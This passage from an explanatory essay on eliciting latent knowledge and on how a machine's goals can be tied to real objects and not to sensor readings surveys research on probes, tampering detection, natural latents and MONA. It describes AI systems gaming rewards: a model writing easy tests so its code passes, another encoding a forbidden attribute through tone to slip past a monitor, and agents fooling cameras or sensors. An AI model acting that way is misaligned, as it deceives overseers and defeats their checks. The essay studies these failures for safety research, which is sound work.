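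Penalising computing time is more promising. To answer a single question, the simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The translator could keep this advantage as the predictor grows. It loses the advantage if the human reasoning is easy in all the training clips, because the simulator then needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to read many parts of a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of difficult clips might prevent this, but they leave the question open.

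A third penalty applies to reporters that wait for the finished video. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief has left with the diamond, but the simulator seems to need the video that people will see. The counterexample is a thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond for ever and only then decides whether to steal it. Before the thief decides, nobody can tell whether the diamond will be stolen, but people are already certain to believe it is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as either question has an answer will finish early and say the diamond is safe.

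A fourth penalty could apply to reporters that work with many predictors, because a simulator works with any predictor that outputs video, while a translator depends on the details of one. The simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other, which takes little memorisation if the predictor follows simple rules.

The last remedy is to compare answers across recordings. Suppose the wax apricot has a seam on one side. The seam faces the camera in one recording and faces away in another with almost identical motor commands. The simulator outputs "wax" for the first and "real" for the second, and a person who sees both answers together may become suspicious. A penalty for inconsistent answers would force the reporter to get this pair right. But a reporter could also learn to give answers that look consistent to people.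 For example, if the seam is hidden in every recording in a set, labelling every apricot in the set "real" is consistent.

These counterexamples neither contradict Friedl and colleagues' theorem nor follow from it. The theorem covers training methods that do not favour any agent over others whose behaviour is equally good, whereas a penalty on what happens inside the reporter does favour some. Even when labels contain learnable mistakes, a large enough penalty could produce a translator that scores slightly worse on the labels, as in the example with 60 points. We still lack a penalty that reliably falls on the reporter that predicts the labeller and not on the translator.

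### Whether the worst case matters

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe one possible case in which it fails. A failure counts only if the question has a clear answer, the predictor has inferred that answer, and the reporter gives a wrong one. The case doesn't have to be likely, and they concede that a predictor that works atom by atom is unrealistic.

An engineer might reasonably object that this standard would rule out most useful technology, since even bridges don't have to survive every possible earthquake. A real network may use many of the same concepts as people because it learned from the same world, in which case the simplest reporter may well be the translator. The report describes some optimists who expect training on easy questions to work in practice, and others who expect to get by with weaker AI systems whose work people can check, at least until those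 systems help to find something better.

The reply is that a method could work on every system people have tested and stop working soon afterwards, when systems begin to outsmart their evaluators. There might be little warning or time to find a replacement. Christiano and colleagues add that, in practice, they can try out an idea much faster on paper than in an experiment.

As with hand-written rewards, much depends on whether people can notice and correct an error. The apricot robot's owner will eventually bite into the wax and can retrain the reporter, so a worst-case guarantee is hardly necessary. If nobody can check a system's results, a reporter that has always agreed with its evaluators could be either translating or simulating, so its good record would be weak evidence that it is translating.

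The guarantee has proved hard to find. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues offered no solution and said that the field had until then lacked a precise framework even for stating the problem.

### Early tests on language models

Researchers can't check a reporter's answers about facts that nobody knows, but they can test it in a situation where the labels, or the model's own outputs, are wrong and the researchers know the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and right answers when the name was Alice. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so a model asked whether 23 + 45 = 78 should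 say "true" for Bob and "false" for Alice.

The team made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions. They used probes instead of a full reporter. Each probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside one layer of the network. They trained each probe on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. The truth and the model's output match for Alice but differ for Bob, so the test measures which of the two the probe tracks.

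On the accuracy measure that Luo and colleagues applied to Robometer, guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own wrong labels scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two. When the questions were not restricted by difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

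So the models still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one, and a simple probe could find the right one without any labels from Bob's contexts. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some on later layers followed the model's output. An engineer who chose a layer by its accuracy on Alice's questions alone could easily have picked a bad one, so Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer whose accuracy on those questions is close to the best.

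They also tested a type of probe that uses almost no labels and relies on consistency, looking for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all of them. Consistency alone was a poor guide to truth, though these probes rarely switched to matching Bob's answers.

The results somewhat favour the optimists, but the set-up made probing easier. Each model learned Alice's correct answers in the same training that taught it Bob's errors. Bob's errors followed simple rules, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model that had learned to fool its evaluators over millions of attempts might store its knowledge in a form that is harder to probe.

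### Tampering with the vault's sensors

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a short computer program. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and a robber and a protector then each run a few lines of code. Three measurements follow: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three readings stay normal because the protector has added an equally hard rock and rewritten the code behind the other two measurements.

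A language model reads the code and learns to predict the measurements. The task is to turn this model into a detector of real diamonds without labels for the scenes that people are assumed not to understand. The training set has 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three measurements are positive in 10,000 of the untrusted examples, but the diamond is missing in 2,000 of those.

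Someone who treats three positive readings as a label for "diamond" therefore trains on 2,000 wrong labels, all of which can be predicted from the code. This is the same problem as with the 10 fooled clips, but it occurs at a much higher rate and with sensors instead of people.

The team's LessWrong post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, reports that no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers. The best method on most of the four datasets was a probe trained to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the sensor readings contradict each other. These contradictions reveal botched tampering, because something must have interfered with at least one of the readings. The probe sometimes also recognised examples in which the tampering had fooled every sensor, but on one dataset it did worse than the simplest alternatives.

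For the apricot robot, this would mean keeping both the camera and the kitchen scale. Early in training, the robot may knock the wax apricot onto the plate and leave the scale reading 15 grams. A probe could learn to recognise the robot's internal state in such failed attempts, and then detect that state when the robot has also learned to add a pebble.

The team regards tampering as the most important and tractable part of the larger problem. A follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than the general task of training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. The first post claims that detecting tampering would solve nearly all ordinary cases in which people can measure the outcome robustly as long as nothing tampers with the measurements. A reader objected in the comments that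 no such measurements exist for most of the important tasks people want from advanced AI. The objection is weak for fruit on a plate, which people can weigh, photograph and cut open, but stronger for a task such as advising on a policy whose effects take 20 years to appear.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a language model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. Neither the training data nor the prompt contained the word, so the model had to infer it. The team recovered the word both by methods that only question the model and by methods that read its internal state. This shows that information a model has been trained to withhold can still be recovered. But a single word is easy to recognise once found, and since questioning alone also worked, the experiment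 gives little evidence that reading the internal state was necessary.

Most earlier methods train a separate network or probe to interpret a model's internal state. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model that can access this state directly and report on it. The paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. Even with direct access, the persona could still learn to give the reports that people would accept if they reward its reports according to what they can verify.

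The most recent results are much stronger than Mallen and colleagues' and come from much more capable models. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods in nine language models. On SHADE-Arena, a test of whether monitors can catch an AI agent secretly sabotaging its task, the probes did better than the competing monitors for two of the three largest models. The probes kept improving as the training data grew to 153,000 examples.

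In another experiment, the researchers pressured a model to give a certain answer and tested whether a probe could detect if that answer matched what the model believed. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best type of probe was nearly perfect, and so was asking the model. For some of the other models, including the smallest, the probe did better than asking.

The results also depended less on the wording of the probe's question in larger models. The probes add a follow-up question and read the model's internal state. On SHADE-Arena, changing the wording of this question changed the accuracy measure by up to 0.33 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 in those with 9 billion or more parameters. If larger models were already harder to read, one would expect the opposite.

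The experiment is good evidence that probes can catch a model that gives one answer under pressure and another without it. But the researchers had to elicit each model's belief to grade the probe's answers, so the experiment covers only beliefs that the model will state in some other context. The vault's fourth scene is harder because the reporter may give the same false answer in every context, having learned only to report what people would believe.

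### What someone said and what is true

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different use of human labels in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their design, Scientist AI, answers questions and pursues no goals of its own. It treats "someone said X" and "X is true" as separate statements. A label is then a fact about what a person said. The system has to explain why the person said it, and one of several possible explanations is that the label is true.

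If a labeller cannot tell 90 clips of a real apricot on the plate from 10 clips of a wax one and marks all 100 as successes, an ordinary reward model learns that the chance of success is 100%. A system of Bengio's kind should give a probability of 100% to "the labeller says there is an apricot" and 90% to "there is an apricot".

When the two kinds of question are separated, a system is no longer penalised for disagreeing with labellers who were fooled. In the example with 1,000 clips, the 10 wrong labels are accurate records of what people said, so a system can predict all 1,000 labels correctly and still report that 10 of them are wrong. In principle, one system can answer both kinds of question, simulating the labeller for one and describing the world for the other.

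The labels alone cannot support the 90% estimate, because all 100 are the same and so contain no information about the wax. If somebody goes into the kitchen after 50 of the attempts and finds 5 wax apricots, the system has a basis for its estimate. Such checks also help determine what the second statement means. Without them, the system could use "there is an apricot" for a hidden variable that means "this looks like an apricot to people", which would explain every label at least as well.

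Friedl and colleagues list Scientist AI among proposals for systems that are honest by design, and say that their results apply to it even though it is not an agent. If its training doesn't favour either of the two meanings of "there is an apricot", perfect labels can't guarantee that it learns the right one. A preference for simple explanations might favour the right meaning, since the presence of apricots also explains weights, smells and the behaviour of wasps, while a labeller's judgement would explain only the labels. This is plausible for a system that learns about the kitchen from many sources. But for a system that learns only from one camera and the labels on its videos, "apricot" and "looks like an apricot" may predict exactly the same data.

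## Defining value over objects in the machine's model of the world

If a robot's world model has a variable for whether there is an apricot on the plate, the designer can make that variable the goal without training the robot to report it. The robot then chooses plans by what its model predicts will happen to the apricot, and uses the camera only as evidence.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* describes how this could work in two steps. First, the agent looks for the program q that best explains its history h of observations and actions, where the best program has the highest value of

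P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q in bits)

Each extra bit of length halves this number, so a longer program is selected only if it makes the history much more probable. The selected program is the agent's world model, and it can contain variables that no sensor shows. In the second step, the agent computes its utility from those variables, averaging over whatever it is unsure of. If an apricot on the plate is worth 1 and an empty plate is worth 0, the utility of a history is the probability, given that history, that the apricot is there.

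An agent that scored its own frames preferred holding up a photograph (worth 0.73) to placing a real apricot (worth 0.59). A model that has learned how photographs work predicts that the apricot will stay in the fruit bowl while the photograph is in front of the lens. Under Hibbard's scheme, holding up the photograph is therefore worth 0, while placing the real apricot is still worth 0.59. The history has to include motor commands because the frames alone would not show that the arm had just raised a photograph.

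### Why the agent keeps looking

An agent of this kind also has a reason to keep its sensors working. Suppose a released apricot stays on the plate 70% of the time, and the robot can retrieve one that rolls off and try once more. If the robot can see whether the apricot stayed, its chance of success is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.91. If it has covered the lens, it doesn't know whether to try again, so its chance remains 0.7.

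Hibbard proves a similar result for a toy world with three yes-or-no variables. The agent can see two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables usually run through a fixed cycle of seven steps, but 1% of the time one of them changes unexpectedly, so an agent that stopped watching would lose track of the cycle. The agent can overwrite both of its observations, which gives it a simple delusion box, but doing so would make its guesses worse. In a second example, overwriting the observations would reduce the agent's average utility from 0.875 to 0.5.

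These are two examples, and Hibbard concedes that he has no proof for a broad class of agents. The argument also relies on the world being unpredictable. In a fully predictable one, an agent with an accurate model has no further use for its sensors. (He also proves that such an agent would not rewrite its own utility function, since it would judge the change by the function it already has. This assumes that nothing else can read or alter its program.)

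*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the claim more formally. A utility function that depends only on the inner state of the world gives an agent no incentive to falsify its observations. But an agent that is still learning its utility function can cheat by shifting the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. Suppose the apricot robot is unsure whether people want the apricot on the plate or in the fruit bowl, where it already lies. If the robot can influence the labels to favour the bowl, it can earn full utility without moving.

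### A specification to match

The designer writes Hibbard's utility function before the model exists, so the function contains a specification of the right variable, such as a description, a set of images or a table of numbers. At first, the agent only learns about its environment. A matching program then looks for a structure in the learned model that fits the specification, and the agent starts to pursue the goal.

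In the three-variable world, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. Hibbard's more realistic example is a function that equals 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy. The agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that fit, but he assumes a program that matches specifications to the model and does not design one.

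For the apricot robot, the designer might supply 50 photographs of apricots and a range of weights. The model may contain one category for apricots, another for small orange fruit and a third for photographs of fruit. Each matches part of the specification, so the proposal avoids the photograph trick only if the matching program has already solved the problem the labels left open.

### The diamond maximiser

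Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* isolates this difficulty with a goal that seems to need no human judgement. An agent with unlimited computing power should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Nobody disputes this definition in ordinary use, yet a programmer might be unable to give the agent this goal for two separate reasons.

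One problem is that the programmer may not know where the agent's model represents diamonds. AIXI, the standard theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computer program that could be producing its sensor readings. The programmer knows what such a program's output means, because it has to match the readings of, say, a webcam, but the inside of the program could be in any format. It might simulate a civilisation whose scientists work out what the webcam will show next, and the programmer would then have to find "diamond" in those scientists' thoughts. Arbital calls this the problem of unknown representation.

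The other reason is that the programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, which Arbital calls the problem of unknown substrate. To isolate this problem, suppose the representation is fixed in advance. The agent considers only universes made of classical atoms, in which the number 6 stands for carbon and each atom carries a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmer can then easily count diamond by finding every 6 whose list contains exactly four 6s.

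In our universe, however, atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics. The agent can't consider that possibility, so it has to explain its readings with a universe of classical atoms. The simplest such universe may contain a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer, and it isn't clear what that would lead it to do in ours.

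A person who learned that carbon nuclei contain six protons would still want the same diamonds. Arbital calls this adjustment utility rebinding and says that nobody has proposed a general formula for it. De Blanc's mapping between two finite models is an attempt at a small part of the problem. Rebinding can also require a decision about values. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person after learning what each part of a brain does.

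The designers of a kitchen robot may not know how its model represents objects. This is a much more immediate problem than particle physics, which is unlikely to confuse the robot. According to Arbital, realistic agents will probably face the representation problem first too, because their models will change to more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before they discover new physics.

### Searching by description

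Arbital suggests, among other things, restricting the agent to models in a language people can read, with explicit objects, categories and causes. A program could then search the model for anything that fits a description. To find diamond, it would look for things that each bond to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The designer could rerun the search whenever the model changed.

For the apricot, people would supply a description like "a round object of 35 to 60 grams that dents when squeezed and rots within a few weeks". This rules out the wax apricot, which does not rot, even if no labeller has ever noticed it. But the description also fits a plum and a small peach. Excluding them takes more conditions, and each condition must correspond to something in the robot's world model. A robot that has only moved fruit for ten seconds at a time would not have needed to learn about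 rotting. The neural networks that robots now use as world models are also not in a language people can read.

A critic in the comments on the article calls the whole problem an artefact of the diamond example. The critic argues that diamonds sound so easy to define that people are tempted to write the goal into the model by hand, which nobody would try with a realistic goal. A realistic agent would learn a concept such as "programmer" from its perceptions, and could relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. This is a fair objection to hand-written definitions, but it makes everything depend on how the agent learns the concept. Labels are the obvious candidate for teaching it.

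### The cause of a labelled picture

When a teacher shows a machine a strawberry through a webcam, the machine receives pixels. According to Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, the teacher means that something that caused these pixels is a strawberry. A machine that learned to assign value to the pixels could achieve its goal with a picture of a strawberry. The machine should therefore identify which cause of the labelled data the labels refer to.

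A frame has many causes, though. In the kitchen, someone buys an apricot, the robot puts it on the plate, light bounces off it and enters the lens, and the camera records a frame. In ordinary recordings, these events all occur together or not at all, so success labels fit each of them equally well.

Labels can distinguish the events if the labeller is in the kitchen. Suppose this person marks an attempt with a real apricot as a success and one with a photograph in front of the lens as a failure, and the final frames are identical. No function of the final frame can fit both labels, and no function of the light entering the lens can either if the light is also the same. To fit both, a learner must use something further back in the causal chain, which it can do if its model has inferred the photograph from other evidence, such as the arm's earlier movements.

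People have to supply labels and also scenes in which the wanted cause and the others don't occur together. Without a correctly labelled scene containing a wax apricot, for example, this method can't distinguish "an apricot is on the plate" from "something apricot-shaped is on the plate", because both are real causes of the picture.

Yudkowsky proposes a test for any solution. The learner must have a causal model of its environment and be able to form concepts at every level of that model, including raw sensor data. It must also be able to fool its own sensors or make fake objects. It passes if it learns a goal about the environment and pursues that goal even when it could fool its sensors.

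### Learning from what the owner does

People can supply their own behaviour instead of labels. Suppose the owner controls the arm, and a program tries to infer from the commands what the owner wants. The program has to define those wants over a set of possible states, and it can use either the robot's ontology or the owner's.

The robot's is easier, because the program already has the robot's model. But using it amounts to assuming that the owner plans with the robot's knowledge. Suppose the owner believes the wax apricot on the shelf is real, while the robot's model represents it as wax. The owner knocks it onto the plate in one step instead of carrying a real one over in five. With a discount factor of 0.9, someone who knew about the wax would do this only if

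0.9 × value of wax ≥ 0.59 × value of a real apricot

The program therefore assigns a wax apricot at least 66% of the value of a real one, although the wax one is worth nothing to the owner. It could instead treat the choice as a mistake, but to predict which mistakes the owner makes, it needs a model of what the owner believes, so it still needs the owner's ontology.

If the program uses the owner's ontology from the start, it has to infer from the same commands how the owner divides up the world, what the owner wants in those terms, and how far the owner falls short of perfect planning. Many combinations will fit the commands. If the program still finds the right one, the robot could search for the plan that looks best according to the owner's beliefs. This uses the robot's faster search but not its better predictions, so the robot would still knock down the wax apricot.

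The robot could also translate the owner's utility function into its own ontology and plan with its own predictions. The wax apricot is then worth nothing, as long as the translation maps "wax on the plate" to "no apricot on the plate". This option uses everything the robot knows, but it also depends most on an accurate translation. A planner that compares thousands of plans will tend to pick one whose outcome is overvalued by the translation, and the owner will never have thought about many of those outcomes.

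### The file that records success

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares three ways of using people's judgements, with bridge-building as an example. The first is to train an ordinary reward model, which the machine can fool by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. People can label such tricks as failures, but they can't list every trick in advance, and the machine keeps learning after they have finished the reward model.

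The second way, model-utility learning, separates the world model from the goal. The machine learns the model only by predicting. A classifier then learns from the labels which states of the model count as success. If the machine considers a trick that nobody has labelled, the classifier may reject it because there is no bridge in the model. When the model changes, the designer can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

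Demski finds a flaw in the labels themselves. An accurate world model of the kitchen also includes the labeller and the file that stores the labels, so one of its variables could be "this attempt is in the file as a success". That variable matches every label by definition, including the mistaken ones, so it always fits at least as well as "there is an apricot on the plate". A robot that valued this variable would try to get attempts recorded as successes, and the apricot would matter only as a means to that.

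| Case | Apricot on the plate? | Does the frame show one? | In the file as a success? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary failure | no | no | no | no |
| Photograph over the lens, labelled by someone in the room | no | yes | no | no |
| Imaginary kitchen where nobody labels anything | yes | yes | no | yes |

The photograph rules out a goal defined on the frame, but not one defined on the file. To rule out the second with an ordinary example, people would have to label an attempt a failure and have the file record it as a success, which is contradictory because the file records their labels.

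Demski's third way is to let people judge the machine's hypotheses, for instance by classifying imaginary cases. The kitchen in the last row is one such case, with an apricot on its plate and no labeller. If the owner calls it a success, the hypothesis about the file is wrong. But the owner can judge the kitchen only if the machine can describe it in terms people understand, which Demski expects to be a hard problem in itself.

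A made-up case can also omit the detail that matters. If the robot's program uses one word for real and wax fruit, the description may contain only "an apricot". The owner will approve it, and the robot won't learn how the owner values wax fruit.

### Wanting things that may not exist

All these proposals involve finding the thing in the machine's model that corresponds to what a person wants. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth considers the possibility that no such thing exists. He treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a model of the world and a utility function. The things the person cares about, such as trees, cars and other people, are mostly latent variables in the person's own model.

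People care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone who hopes a missing friend is happy wants the friend to be happy, even if no news will ever come. But a latent variable belongs to a particular model. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Suppose the owner wants an apricot on the plate to please a grandmother's ghost. The robot will repeat the owner's bad predictions if it plans with the owner's model, but its own better model contains no ghost to please.

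Even when the person's variables correspond to something real, they may be hard to learn about. The person may never have thought about the thing, and may not have seen enough to settle it. Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a mass killing, but it appears in few of the pictures, usually as a news report. The person ranks those pictures low, and the AI concludes that killings should stay out of the news.

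People could rank the AI's actions instead of judging pictures, but they would then have to predict what each action will lead to, and they may lack the time or knowledge to do so. An action may not even fit their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's. Watching how people behave has limits too, because we can't learn from it how much they value the happiness of strangers whom their choices can't affect.

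The word "apricot" is much more likely than "ghost" to correspond to something in a machine's model of the world. Wentworth argues that an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, since examining one tree helps to predict the next. The same is true of apricots. This raises the question of when a variable in one mind's model must have a counterpart in another's.

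### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer this for a simple case. Two agents, here the owner and the robot, have models that cover the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and each uses some latent variable to explain how the two are connected. The owner's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

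- Mediation: once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

If both conditions hold, the owner's variable is a function of whatever variable the robot uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. By redundancy, we can calculate the owner's variable from either X₁ or X₂. Once we know the robot's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because that variable fully explains their connection. The two calculations are then independent too, yet they always give the same result. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary, so the robot's variable determines the owner's.

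The converse also holds. The robot could use X₁ as its variable, since once X₁ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. It could equally use X₂. If the owner's variable is to be a function of the robot's in every case, it must satisfy redundancy, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

For example, a fruit is equally likely to be a real apricot or a wax one, and somebody weighs it on a noisy kitchen scale many times in the morning and many times in the afternoon. Either batch of weighings is enough to tell which it is with 99% accuracy, and the errors in the two batches are independent. "Real or wax" then satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy approximately.

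We can measure the approximation in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. After one batch, 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the fruit remain. The theorem's bound is

uncertainty left ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

so the robot's variable leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the fruit is real. The robot may represent density to three decimal places and have nothing labelled "wax", but someone who knew the value of its variable could almost always work out the answer. If each batch were a single reading that was right only 80% of the time, the bound would be 1.44 bits. There was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

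Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches, except when the coin is close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits. So someone who knew the exact bias could almost always work out which side came up more often, but the majority alone would not reveal the exact bias.

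### What this guarantees for an apricot

The result depends on which observations the two agents share. If X₁ and X₂ are two videos of the plate, and wax looks the same as fruit, neither video is enough to tell whether the apricot is real, so redundancy fails for "there is an apricot on the plate". It may hold for "something that looks like an apricot is on the plate", in which case that variable has the guaranteed translation. Adding two batches of weighings removes this obstacle, because either batch is enough to tell whether the fruit is wax.

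Requiring both agents to make the same predictions is a serious restriction. An owner who has never heard of wax apricots will not expect two batches of readings around 15 grams, but the robot may. The error bound allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but the theorem assumes that the predictions agree exactly. The agents may still disagree about other observations, so they can look for parts of the world where their predictions match. But a translation matters most where the robot knows something the owner doesn't, and their predictions are likely to differ there.

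Where the conditions do hold, the theorem shows that a translation exists but does not provide one. The robot's variable may consist of 2,000 numbers, and the function that turns them into "real" or "wax" could be complicated. Labels could help find this function, as they could help train a direct translator, but with the same risk that several functions fit all the labels. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to discover which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard.

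Many distributions have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share a quantity that we can calculate from either one, and are otherwise independent. Temperature comes close for a gas in a sealed container, since any sizeable part of the gas gives nearly the same estimate, and distant parts have little else in common. In a comment on *natural latents the concepts*, a reader asks how the theory handles information present only in a combination of parts. For example, the owner might have an ordinary preference that the two halves on a plate come from the same apricot. Neither half alone determines whether they match, so this variable fails redundancy.

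There is some evidence that minds often arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every way of dividing up the world. They also cite work in which different neural networks developed similar representations. The evidence from neural networks is weaker than it looks, because most of them learned from photographs and text made by people and may have picked up human categories from them. A robot that learned only from its own camera and motors might not learn those categories.

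Finally, a world can contain many natural latents. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objects that the theory does not identify the few that matter to people. In the kitchen, the brightness of the lamp, the colour of the plate and the position of the table could all qualify, since the robot can estimate each from either half of a recording. The owner still has to indicate that the goal concerns the apricot. A label of "success" can do that only in scenes where judging by the apricot's position would give a different label from judging by anything else the robot could take "success" to mean.

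## Asking people for something other than a judgement of success

Besides labelling success, people can rate an action before the apricot robot takes it, answer factual questions about a recording, or take over the controls. A designer can also keep the success labels and change how the program interprets them. Each option avoids some of the errors a robot can learn from labels, but depends on an assumption that can fail.

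### Approving one action at a time

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. An agent of this kind estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking it over, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It ignores the ratings it might receive for later actions. The person does the planning, by giving high ratings to actions that seem likely to lead to a good result. (TAMER, the Tetris program, chose its actions in a similar way.)

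Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. At each step, the agent maximises

reward for this step + approval for this step

and training gives no weight to anything later, as if the discount factor were 0.

For the apricot robot, holding a photograph in front of the lens took three steps. A robot that plans ahead values the first step, picking up the photograph, at 0.73 because of the reward at the end. Under MONA, the robot's only reward for a step is the person's rating of it. That rating might be 0.1 for picking up a photograph and 0.8 for reaching towards the fruit bowl, so the robot reaches for the bowl. This works even if the person doesn't know the trick exists and the finished picture would have fooled them.

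Farquhar and colleagues call a trick like the photograph a multi-step reward hack, meaning that it needs at least two steps to get the high reward. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the person about its current action.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests, and it earned a high reward for code that did badly on a separate, more thorough set of tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward and wrote better code. Both models received the same feedback, so the difference came from whether training credited the tests with the reward the code earned later.

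In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

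But the approval must not depend on the result. When the team instead had a fixed model make the decision and rated each summary by how that decision scored, the hidden signals came back. Similarly, if someone rates the blow to the shelf only after watching the wax apricot land on the plate, they will rate it highly.

### What approval costs

Knocking down the wax apricot takes one step, so a short horizon doesn't prevent it. The robot will avoid it only if the person gives hitting the shelf a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in their programming task, where the model could write code that contained the expected answers. They advise designers to divide a task into the largest steps that people can judge accurately. "Reach for the fruit bowl" is about the right size. A motor command that lasts a tenth of a second is too small, because nobody can tell what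 its seven numbers will make the robot do.

Ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the shortest path to the plate passes close to a glass. The robot thinks there is a 1% chance that taking this path would break the glass, and that the person knows whether it would. If the person rates the best path 1 and every other path 0, the short path has an expected rating of 0.99 and a longer, safe path has 0.01, so the robot risks the glass. When the short path is safe, the person should rate the longer one nearly as highly, since it wastes only a second. If that rating is 0.995, the longer path has the higher expected rating and the robot takes it.

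The main drawback is that the robot won't learn good actions whose purpose people can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, so they would not have approved it in advance. In early 2025, the researchers thought better monitoring was the wiser choice for the systems of the time, and that MONA should be ready for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

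The method also needs a good source of approval. A third experiment uses a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. If pushing in one box takes 8 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in two takes 20, the rewards are 0.92 and 1.80. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, which a designer wouldn't normally have. When they added noise to this approval, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, which makes blocking the camera more likely. Even with a lot of noise, though, there were some horizons at which the agent performed well without cheating.

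Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples. In the original data, ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5% of attempts, while exact approval produced none and led to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. The best learned approval also produced no cheating, but led to the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of attempts. This was a small pilot study with mostly single runs, and the agent with the best learned approval trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. We therefore don't know whether an agent trained with learned approval would still avoid cheating once it became competent.

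### Allowing for what the labeller believed

Lang and Forré keep ordinary feedback but interpret each score as a judgement of what the labeller believes happened. Let r be the worth of a real apricot on the plate and f the worth of a wax one. Suppose the wax apricot has a seam on one side, and a labeller scores three clips.

| What is on the plate | What the labeller believes | Score | What the program learns |
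|---|---|---|---|
| Real apricot | Real apricot | 1 | r = 1 |
| Wax apricot, seam hidden | Real apricot | 1 | r = 1 |
| Wax apricot, seam visible | Wax apricot | 0 | f = 0 |

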